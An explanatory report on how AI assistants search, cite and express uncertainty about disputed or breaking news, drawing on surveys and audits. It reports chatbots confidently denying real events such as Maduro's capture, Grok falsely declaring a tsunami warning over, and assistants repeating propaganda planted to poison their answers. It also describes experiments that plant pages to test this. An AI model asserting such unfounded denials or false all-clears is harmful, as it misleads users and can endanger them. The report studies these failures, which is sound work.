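# How AI assistants should present sources and uncertainty when accounts of an event conflict

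## How an assistant answers a question about a disputed event

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and all three can search the web before they answer. People ask them about wars, disasters and political crises while the events are still going on, when reliable reports are scarcest and the parties have the most to gain from having their own account believed. To answer, the assistant chooses which pages to read, which sources to name and how sure to sound, and the reader sees almost none of these choices.

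The *Digital News Report 2026*, from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call a chatbot their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

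A separate survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of the report's authors, gives a similar figure for the six countries with earlier data, where 9% use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Far more people come across machine-written answers without seeking them out. About 57% had seen or used one in a search engine during the previous week. Google switches off its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for some queries about breaking news. But the Reuters Institute found that they still appeared for background questions about the same events, and a question about who did what in a war can easily be treated as either breaking news or background.

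### From question to answer

A model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so training teaches it nothing about later events. Developers address this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and the model answers from both those documents and its training. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to work published in 2020 and notes that the major commercial assistants have adopted it. Suppose, for example, that a fuel depot explodes in Tarvask, an invented city that the army has closed to outsiders, and someone asks an assistant what caused it.

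The assistant first decides whether to search or answer directly, based on the question, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, lists recent events, current prices and explicit requests as reasons to search, and established facts and creative writing as reasons to answer directly. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI search systems in September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o typically cited no pages when searching was optional, while Google's AI Overviews cited about nine. GPT-4o did search on trending topics, but it still retrieved the fewest links of the five. When a model doesn't search, its answer about a new event can be wrong with no sign of the error in the text.

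If the model does search, it turns the question into one or more short queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for the narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025". Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. The wording matters a great deal for the Tarvask question, because "Tarvask gas explosion" and "Tarvask drone strike" each already contain an answer and will bring back different pages.

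A search engine returns a list of results for the queries. In Claude's case, each result includes the page's address, its title and the date it was last updated. The model can then open some of these pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* takes an address and returns the page's text with the time of retrieval. The text may come from a cache and be older than the live page, which matters when officials revise a casualty figure every hour. The tool also cuts off text beyond a limit that the developer can set, and it cannot read pages that a browser has to assemble by running scripts. Some good pages are also missing because reputable publishers often restrict the crawlers that collect pages for AI systems, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026).

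Full pages hold far more text than the answer needs, so the system selects passages. To build a test set from Google's top ten results, Cattan and colleagues cut each page into windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), starting a new window every 256 tokens so that neighbours overlapped by half. A small model turned each window and the question into lists of numbers. They scored each window by multiplying its list by the question's, number by number, and adding up the products, then kept the highest-scoring windows. This score measures likeness to the question, not reliability, so a rumour that uses the questioner's words can outscore a careful report that does not. With Claude's newer search tool, the model instead writes and runs a short program that filters the results.

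The amount of text kept at this step can affect whether sources appear to conflict. When Cattan and colleagues searched for the year Toyota began, the short snippets under the search results gave several dates, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars.

Next, the model writes an answer based on the question and the selected passages. It can also draw on its training, and the answer does not show which statements came from the passages and which came from training.

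In the last step, the system adds citations, which are links offered as evidence for its statements. It takes the draft and the passages and returns the same text with links, although in the products writing and citing look like a single operation. Google ties each link to an exact stretch of characters. In its example, the sentence on Spain's victory in the Euro 2024 football final links to Al Jazeera and the next sentence links to UEFA. Claude's citations can include up to 150 characters of the cited page. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a model often consults more pages than it cites. It can therefore consult two pages that contradict each other and cite only one. OpenAI also warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. There is some evidence for this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study in which journalists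 judged more than 3,000 answers from four assistants and found serious sourcing problems in a third of them.

### Four situations that people call "contested"

Twenty minutes after the explosion in Tarvask, no reliable report exists. A search returns some anonymous posts and an old article about the depot. Researchers call this kind of gap a data void. The assistant should say that the cause is not yet known and that asking again in a few hours may help.

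Available reports can also be out of date. Suppose an earthquake strikes a mountain province. At noon a news agency reports 40 dead, and by evening the civil defence office has counted 310. An assistant searching that night finds both figures. Each was a correct count of the bodies found by that hour, so the two don't contradict each other. The assistant should give the later figure and the time it was issued.

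A week after the explosion, the army still bars reporters and investigators from Tarvask. The government blames a gas leak, while a rebel group says it hit the depot with a drone. The only sources with access are those that gain if people believe them. Further searching turns up no new witnesses because every page traces back to one side or the other. An assistant can report both claims, say who makes each, and add that no independent observer has seen the site.

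Two months after an earthquake, two well-placed sources give different death tolls. The health ministry counts 1,900 dead from hospital and morgue records. A relief agency that worked in every district counts 2,600 from burials. Both had access and a method, and neither is necessarily lying, because people whose families buried them immediately may never have passed through a hospital. The reader needs both totals and an explanation of how each was reached.

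A contested claim, strictly, is a factual claim on which sources with some standing disagree, or which only an interested party asserts. The rival explanations for Tarvask and the two final death tolls fit that definition. The noon and evening counts do not, and an assistant that presents them as a dispute invents one. (Cattan and colleagues sort conflicts between documents into types of their own, with a recommended form of answer for each.)

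The situations also differ in how easily a machine can recognise them. It can often identify an old figure from the dates on the pages, but it is harder to detect that reporters had no access. A hundred articles about Tarvask look like thorough coverage, yet only one line in one of them may mention that no reporter got in, and that line can easily be left out when passages are selected.

### One sentence written four ways

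Four similar-sounding words describe different links between a statement and its source. Suppose the assistant has fetched one report on Tarvask, from an invented agency called Northern Wire, which reads: "At least twelve people died in the explosion, the governor's office said." The assistant's first draft is "The explosion killed twelve people." Each row below corrects or adds to that draft in a different way.

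| Property | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Grounding | The explosion killed at least twelve people. |
| Citation | The explosion killed at least twelve people (link to Northern Wire). |
| Attribution | The explosion killed at least twelve people, according to the governor's office. |
| Provenance | The explosion killed at least twelve people, a figure that the governor's office posted online and Northern Wire repeated without sending anyone to the city. |

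An answer is grounded when the documents given to the model support its claims. The draft was not grounded, because "twelve" is a firmer claim than "at least twelve". A strict reader would object that even the repaired sentence goes too far, because Northern Wire reports only what the governor's office said. On that view, a disputed figure is grounded only if the answer attributes it. Google uses the word more loosely in the product name "Grounding with Google Search". The product connects the model to the web, but even when that connection works, a sentence in the answer can state more than the pages support.

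A citation gives the reader somewhere to check, but here it also makes the figure look like the agency's own finding, which it is not. Attribution states in the sentence itself who is making the claim, so readers who never open a link still see it. Provenance is where the claim came from and who passed it on, and in this case it shows that the office and the agency count as only one source. All four sentences would repeat the number even if the governor's office had invented it, though a reader of the last one has the best chance of suspecting that.

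### What a fluent answer hides

Anyone who types the Tarvask question into an ordinary search engine gets about ten headlines, each with an outlet and usually a date. Some give a gas leak as the cause and others a drone, so the reader can see the disagreement before opening anything. An assistant turns the same pages into a paragraph in one voice, and unless it mentions the disagreement, the reader has to go through the links to find it.

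Kirsten and colleagues took questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed from logs of real chatbot use, and put them to five AI systems and to ordinary Google search. Google's top ten results all pointed the same way for only 16% of the questions, yet the AI systems gave a plain yes 55% of the time, a plain no 19% and a mixed verdict 26%. The gap between these figures somewhat overstates the problem, because the test counts nine results for yes and one for no as disagreement, when a plain yes may be the right answer. A language model also did the labelling, and the questions concerned everyday matters such as the titles of K-pop songs. Even so, the AI systems' verdicts usually did not reflect disagreement that was visible in the search results.

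An assistant that gives a single verdict can also change it when asked again. When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, with randomness at its lowest setting where the system allowed that, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed, depending on the system. Google's AI Overview first denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre and then affirmed it, and someone who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt either answer.

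Assistants also tend to use less cautious wording when they can search. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 old Google queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's unaided answers, 1.5% when the same model could search, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. The two GPT-4o-mini figures give the cleaner comparison, since the Overviews run on a different model. Part of the drop is surely justified, because most of the queries had settled answers and looking up a settled fact is a good reason to stop hedging. Searching would not justify hedging less about Tarvask, because the pages it brings back are themselves unsure or partisan.

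Ordinary search results leave readers to weigh the sources themselves, though readers seldom look beyond the first few results. They can also show a conflict where none exists, as the Toyota snippets did. An assistant that has read the full articles is better able to clear up such a case. It can also describe a real conflict in a sentence: the government blames a gas leak, the rebels claim a drone strike, and no outside investigator has reached the depot. The headlines show the two competing claims, but most leave out the lack of access.

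## Events newer than the model's training

With breaking news, a wrong decision about whether to search can spoil an answer before the assistant has read a single source.

### The decision to search

Developers put instructions about web search in the system prompt, a text the model receives before every conversation. The model then judges whether the question calls for fresh information. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model's judgment by sending the same 1,000 real user questions to four companies' models through the developer interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web when answering 140 of the questions, DeepSeek-v4-flash 584, Grok-4.3 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 825.

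The researchers then swapped search instructions between OpenAI models, using copies of the system prompts that outsiders had extracted and published. o4-mini's instructions include "Err on the side of over-browsing". It searched 634 times with them and 478 times with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions. GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times with its own instructions and only 169 times with o4-mini's. Most of the difference between the models seems to come from their training, which users can't inspect. The figure of 140 is surprisingly low, because half of the 1,000 questions had set off a search when people first typed them into ChatGPT. This may be because the app and the developer interface behave differently, an objection that companies also raised against tests by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity.

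The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions drawn from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. But when a news question contained no time cue, such as "2025" or "latest", GPT-5 mini's search rate fell from 98% to 82% and Grok's from 99% to 77%. Mistral Small's fell from 34% to 2%, and it often chose the option "not enough information" without searching. The researchers ran each question once and told most of the models to search sparingly, so the exact rates may not carry over to consumer apps. The effect of time cues still matters because people asking about something that happened the same day rarely mention the date.

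Models are much less accurate about recent events when they don't search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports from 9 to 22 February 2026, mostly within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. When the researchers switched search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Even these lower scores overstate what the models knew, since a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time and some options are easy to rule out. In a one-day comparison, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer in their own words. Each question also stated the day's date, which probably encouraged searching.

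Assistants are searching more often. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of answers involving a search rose on all four. Searching doesn't always improve the answers. On the 140 questions for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, a second model rated its factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 when search was disabled. On the 825 questions for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search, the ratings were 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant results can also make a model less likely to say that a question has no known answer. For a possible news event, though, an unnecessary search usually adds only a few seconds, while skipping a necessary one can lead the assistant to deny something that happened.

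### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. That day, Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had announced the operation on social media hours after the attack. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the technology magazine WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Perplexity is an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

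Asked about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and "Maduro is still in power in Venezuela", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity called the premise "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and said that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom WIRED consulted, tried ChatGPT himself a couple of hours later and concluded that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem. His article *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

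WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model learns nothing after its knowledge cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, the same month that *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists for GPT-5. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). When its researchers put WIRED's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It called the failure a product defect because the companies advertise search as the feature that keeps answers current.

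Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and that Perplexity devotes less computing power to such questions, so the answer may have come from stale data.

The Tow Center has the better argument about ChatGPT. A cutoff explains why the model lacked the news, but not why a product with a search tool didn't search, and Claude and Gemini have cutoffs too. But the retest on 5 January is weaker evidence of inconsistency. If OpenAI had changed something on Saturday morning, as Marcus suspected, the researchers were testing a repaired product. Far more pages also covered the capture by then. We can't tell from one wrong answer and one right answer two days apart whether ChatGPT's decisions about when to search are erratic or had been corrected. Outsiders also can't check Perplexity's explanation, which concerns how its system routes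 questions.

AI assistants have denied real events. Five hours after a gunman shot at Trump on 13 July 2024, ChatGPT called reports of an assassination attempt misinformation, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*. After the US activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI gave some false answers, including denials that the shooting had happened. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), a machine-written summary in an incident database, reports these errors.

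### What a missing record is worth

In the denials of 3 January, AI assistants concluded that an event had not happened because they had no record of it. For older events, that inference is often reasonable. If US troops had captured a foreign president in 2015, thousands of pages in the training data would mention it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having no record if the event happened, and is almost certain to have none if it didn't. The missing record then lowers the odds that the event happened by a factor of about 1,000.

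If an event is said to have happened after the model's training cutoff, the model has no record of it whether or not it happened. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds that the event happened by the chance of the evidence if it did, divided by the chance of the evidence if it didn't. Here the evidence is the missing record, and both chances are 1, so the odds don't change.

The question provides some evidence, because people are more likely to ask why something happened if it happened. Suppose a model puts the odds that the US captured Maduro in the fifteen months since its cutoff at 1 to 1,000, and that people are 200 times as likely to ask WIRED's question if the capture took place as if it didn't. The odds rise to 200 to 1,000, a probability of about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how a model can have too little evidence to confirm a claim and still be wrong to deny it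 without searching.

A model's knowledge may not end at a single clear date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events to find where their accuracy drops. Most models had one or two such points and some had three, so a model may also lack information about events from shortly before its official cutoff. For events after the last drop, the share of questions that models declined to answer ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that developers can train a model to acknowledge when it lacks information.

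A model needs today's date to recognize that an event may be newer than its training, and it can't reliably infer the date from what it learned in training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on who currently held various titles. The versions trained to follow instructions declined to answer 54% of the questions and often named an earlier holder when they did answer. Developers can supply the date in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.1, according to *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). They can also supply individual facts. Willison explains that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, whose knowledge extends to January 2026.

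Developers have a reason to make assistants question what users tell them. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in real news questions, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Propagandists also plant false premises on purpose. But an assistant needs evidence to either accept or reject a premise. The Tow Center also objected to the tone of the denials, which could persuade people that someone had manipulated them when they had only read the news.

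Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September 2026) has a better rule. It tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search, and to direct the user to web search where newer information could change the answer. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text covers only some chats with search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on.

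Under that rule, ChatGPT could have answered on 3 January: "My training data ends in September 2024 and I haven't searched the web, so I can't tell whether this happened. You can check a current news site." But ChatGPT had a search tool, so it should have searched and then written something like "President Trump announced this morning that US forces had captured Maduro and flown him out of Venezuela." It could then have discussed the reasons, which WIRED had asked about.

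### Warnings and death tolls

Even an assistant that searches can give information that is hours old. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 1.8% of errors to outdated information or confused timeframes, but their questions were about fixed details from a published article. If someone on a beach asks whether a tsunami warning is still in force, the answer can change while the assistant is writing.

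On 29 July 2025, a powerful earthquake off the coast of Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrongly told users that the alerts were over (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). One answer ended "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe" (The Star, 2025, *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*). Hawaii's warning was in force from 2.43 p.m. until after 10.30 p.m., when authorities downgraded it to an advisory, and the waves did not arrive until the evening. Four minutes after one false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

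The false all-clear involves much the same error as the Maduro denials. A lack of reported damage is not evidence of safety if the waves have not arrived yet.

An "as of" time turns a claim about the present into a claim about a fixed moment. "Hawaii is under a tsunami warning" became false that night, but "as of 3.20 p.m., Hawaii was under a tsunami warning" remains true. A reader at 9 p.m. can see that the second sentence is almost six hours old. The time is also still visible in a screenshot or when someone reopens the chat the next day.

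An answer that reports a death toll should give the time officials made the count, or the time the figure was published if the time of the count isn't available, and say which it is. The assistant fetches the page after both, so using the time of the fetch would make an old figure look new, especially if the page came from a cache.

The date of the assistant's information must also qualify the whole claim. Perplexity's answer about Maduro flatly denied the capture and only then added "as of late 2025". Perplexity could have said that Maduro was president in the latest reports it had, from late 2025, and that it couldn't rule out a change since then.

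Wrongly reporting that an evacuation order or warning has been cancelled is more dangerous than repeating one that has expired. An expired tsunami warning may keep people on high ground for a few unnecessary hours, but a false all-clear can send them back to the shore before the waves arrive. An assistant should therefore report a cancellation only when it has found the notice from the authority that issued the warning, and it should give the time of that notice. Unnecessary evacuations can also cause harm, particularly at hospitals, so the answer should point to the authority's live updates.

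Death tolls change for different reasons, and an assistant should say which one applies. In the invented earthquake from the previous section, a news agency reported 40 dead at noon and the civil defence office counted 310 by evening. The table continues that example.

| What changed | How the answer could put it |
|---|---|
| Rescuers found more bodies | At least 310 people had died as of 7 p.m., according to the civil defence office, up from 40 reported at noon. |
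| Officials corrected a mistake | The civil defence office lowered its count to 290 at 9 p.m. because it had listed 20 people twice. |
| Officials changed what they count | The office's total rose to 450 at midnight because it now includes 160 missing people whom it presumes dead. |

The figure of 40 was right when the agency reported it, but 310 was wrong from the start. The rise to 450 doesn't mean that rescuers found another 160 bodies. An assistant that gives only the newest number hides these differences, and a reader who saw 310 on television may think someone is lying. If the assistant gave the earlier figure in the same conversation, it should say that the new one replaces it.

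## Finding reports when reliable ones are scarce

An assistant can search immediately, read every date correctly and still find no report it should trust. In the first minutes after the explosion in Tarvask, the invented closed city, most of what the assistant reads will come from whoever publishes next.

### How a data void fills

A data void occurs when people start searching for something before anyone reliable has written about it. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people posted false claims online blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and searches for the town's name returned those claims. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from Golebiewski and boyd, who first described data voids in search engines.

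Reporters usually fill a void like that within a day or two. A void around an invented name can last much longer, because no newspaper has a reason to write about a person who doesn't exist. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes such a case. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Until then, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. The Danish Defence Command said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots, including Meta's, repeated the story as fact.

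The name in the question was the main reason the search went wrong. A search for "Jepp Hansen" turns up pages containing those words, and choosing passages that resemble the question favours the same pages. If fifty sites copy the report, fifty newsrooms seem to have confirmed it, though there is still only one source. If someone had asked instead whether any Danish soldiers had died in Ukraine, a search could have turned up Danish newspapers.

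To test how little material is needed to reach an AI assistant's answers, Guerra and colleagues put 56 harmless made-up claims online, each on a single page. One said that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Pages with claims tied to a recent event appeared most often. Pages that search engines had not indexed never appeared.

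Of the answers that used or cited a planted page, 73% gave no warning about it. Users who sounded sceptical got a warning in 41% of these cases, and users who asked neutrally got one in 16%. All the questions contained the invented terms or claims, so the results apply to people who have already heard a rumour and want to check it. Those people most need the warning, and an assistant should give it even if they don't sound doubtful.

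### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, and produce no original content. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and now covers 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

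Few people read the network's sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was aimed at machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of text so that language models will absorb it. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

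Links to the network also appear in more respectable places, including Wikipedia and the notes that X users attach to misleading posts, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Some developers try to keep the network's material out of their models. The makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed the network's domains from their training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

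### Does flooding the web change the answers?

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, thinks it does. Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 of the network's false stories, repeated them 33% of the time. According to DW, the chatbots gave the correct facts in less than half of the cases and refused to answer in the rest. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the issue because it offers AI developers a service that supplies corrections to false claims.

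In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed both the figure and the explanation. They complained that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also proposed a way to test the two explanations. If the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should appear in answers to all sorts of questions about Russia and Ukraine, but if data voids were the cause, the sites should appear only where a search finds little else.

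On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five copied very specific claims from Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The researchers ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. All 34 were responses to the ten narrow questions from NewsGuard and the Pravda stories.

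This weakly supports the data-void explanation. Three broad questions are a small sample, and nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so the result may partly reflect how Microsoft's search works. The two explanations also conflict less than they seem to. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without targeting them.

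Later evidence mostly supports this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) tested five models with questions generated automatically from documented propaganda and news items. They found much less propaganda in the answers than the small tests had suggested, and very little when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

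NewsGuard's own findings also fit the explanation that chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods when reliable reports are scarce. Sadeghi writes that all the chatbots except DeepSeek answered correctly about the massacre at Bucha, which newspapers had covered in many languages. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable pages. Blocking one set of sites does little if better sources don't replace them. NewsGuard's co-chief executive later published a commentary headlined *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, so the two camps now agree on much of the mechanism, though they still differ over how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

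Where reliable reports are scarce, publishing fact-checks should help models reject false claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports on 2,268 answers from four models about 63 fabrications. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. Some of that gap may come from coverage by other outlets, since fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims. But the models also repeated specific wording from published corrections, which suggests they had learned from them in training. When a story broke only this morning, no one has yet published a fact-check or trained a new model.

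### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Most audits of chatbots don't compare the answers with what the user would have found through an ordinary search. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-check of each. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question asking whether something had happened and a leading question that assumed it had and asked why.

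They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also typed the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and kept the AI summaries that appeared above the results on all but Yandex, which rarely produced any.

NPR checked three things about each AI answer:

- whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise straight away
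- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources anywhere in the text
- whether it ended at the right conclusion

An answer with three yeses counted as a "debunk", one with three noes as a complete "fail", and one with a mixture as "muddled". The muddled answers included one from Meta AI that didn't express caution until its sixth paragraph.

The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives. For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. The search summaries did worse overall. Google's corrected most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and Bing showed one for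 fewer than half.

To compare AI tools with ordinary search, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false claim uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. The rule favors search engines, because one sound link is enough for the page to pass even if the reader clicks on another. That makes the chatbots' lead more convincing and the summaries' poor result worse.

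Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The objection about rarity is partly right, because the test can't show how often the average user gets a false answer. But data voids occur on rare questions, and someone who has just seen the monastery story on social media will ask one. The objection about useful context applies to some extent to answers labelled "muddled", but much less to complete fails, which by definition contained no accurate analysis of the claim or its sources.

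NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a narrative. The test can't show whether poor sources caused these failures or whether the hardest questions had few good sources available.

### Why the failure rates don't line up

NewsGuard's longest series of audits appears to show chatbots getting worse. They gave false answers to 18% of its questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to figures reposted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero. Sadeghi attributes the change to chatbots answering from live web searches instead of citing their knowledge cutoffs or declining sensitive questions.

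As chatbots refused fewer questions, both good and bad answers became more common. Chatbots neither refused nor repeated the falsehood 51% of the time in 2024 and 65% in 2025. If nothing else had changed, then of every 31 questions that chatbots used to refuse, about 17 now received a false answer and 14 a sound one. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a real increase but much smaller than the near-doubling in the headline. NewsGuard also tests different claims each time, so some of the rise may come from harder questions.

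In August 2025, the share of false answers ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's Pi. The scores are multiples of about 3.33 points, which implies that each chatbot was asked 30 questions and that Claude gave two fewer false answers than Gemini. One question was whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He hadn't, but The Decoder reported that six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, said he had.

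NewsGuard published two more audits in the summer of 2026. The July audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), reported how often 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in English and in Mandarin. The August audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), compared seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones.

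| Test | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, three of them on widely debunked claims | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard's series, August 2025 | Controversial news topics | Repeating the false claim | 35% |
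| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 10 pro-China claims, in neutral and leading forms | Repeating the false claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims from three countries, in neutral and leading forms | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | Pro-China claims | Failing to debunk, including by refusing | 24% for Western chatbots, 53% for Chinese ones |

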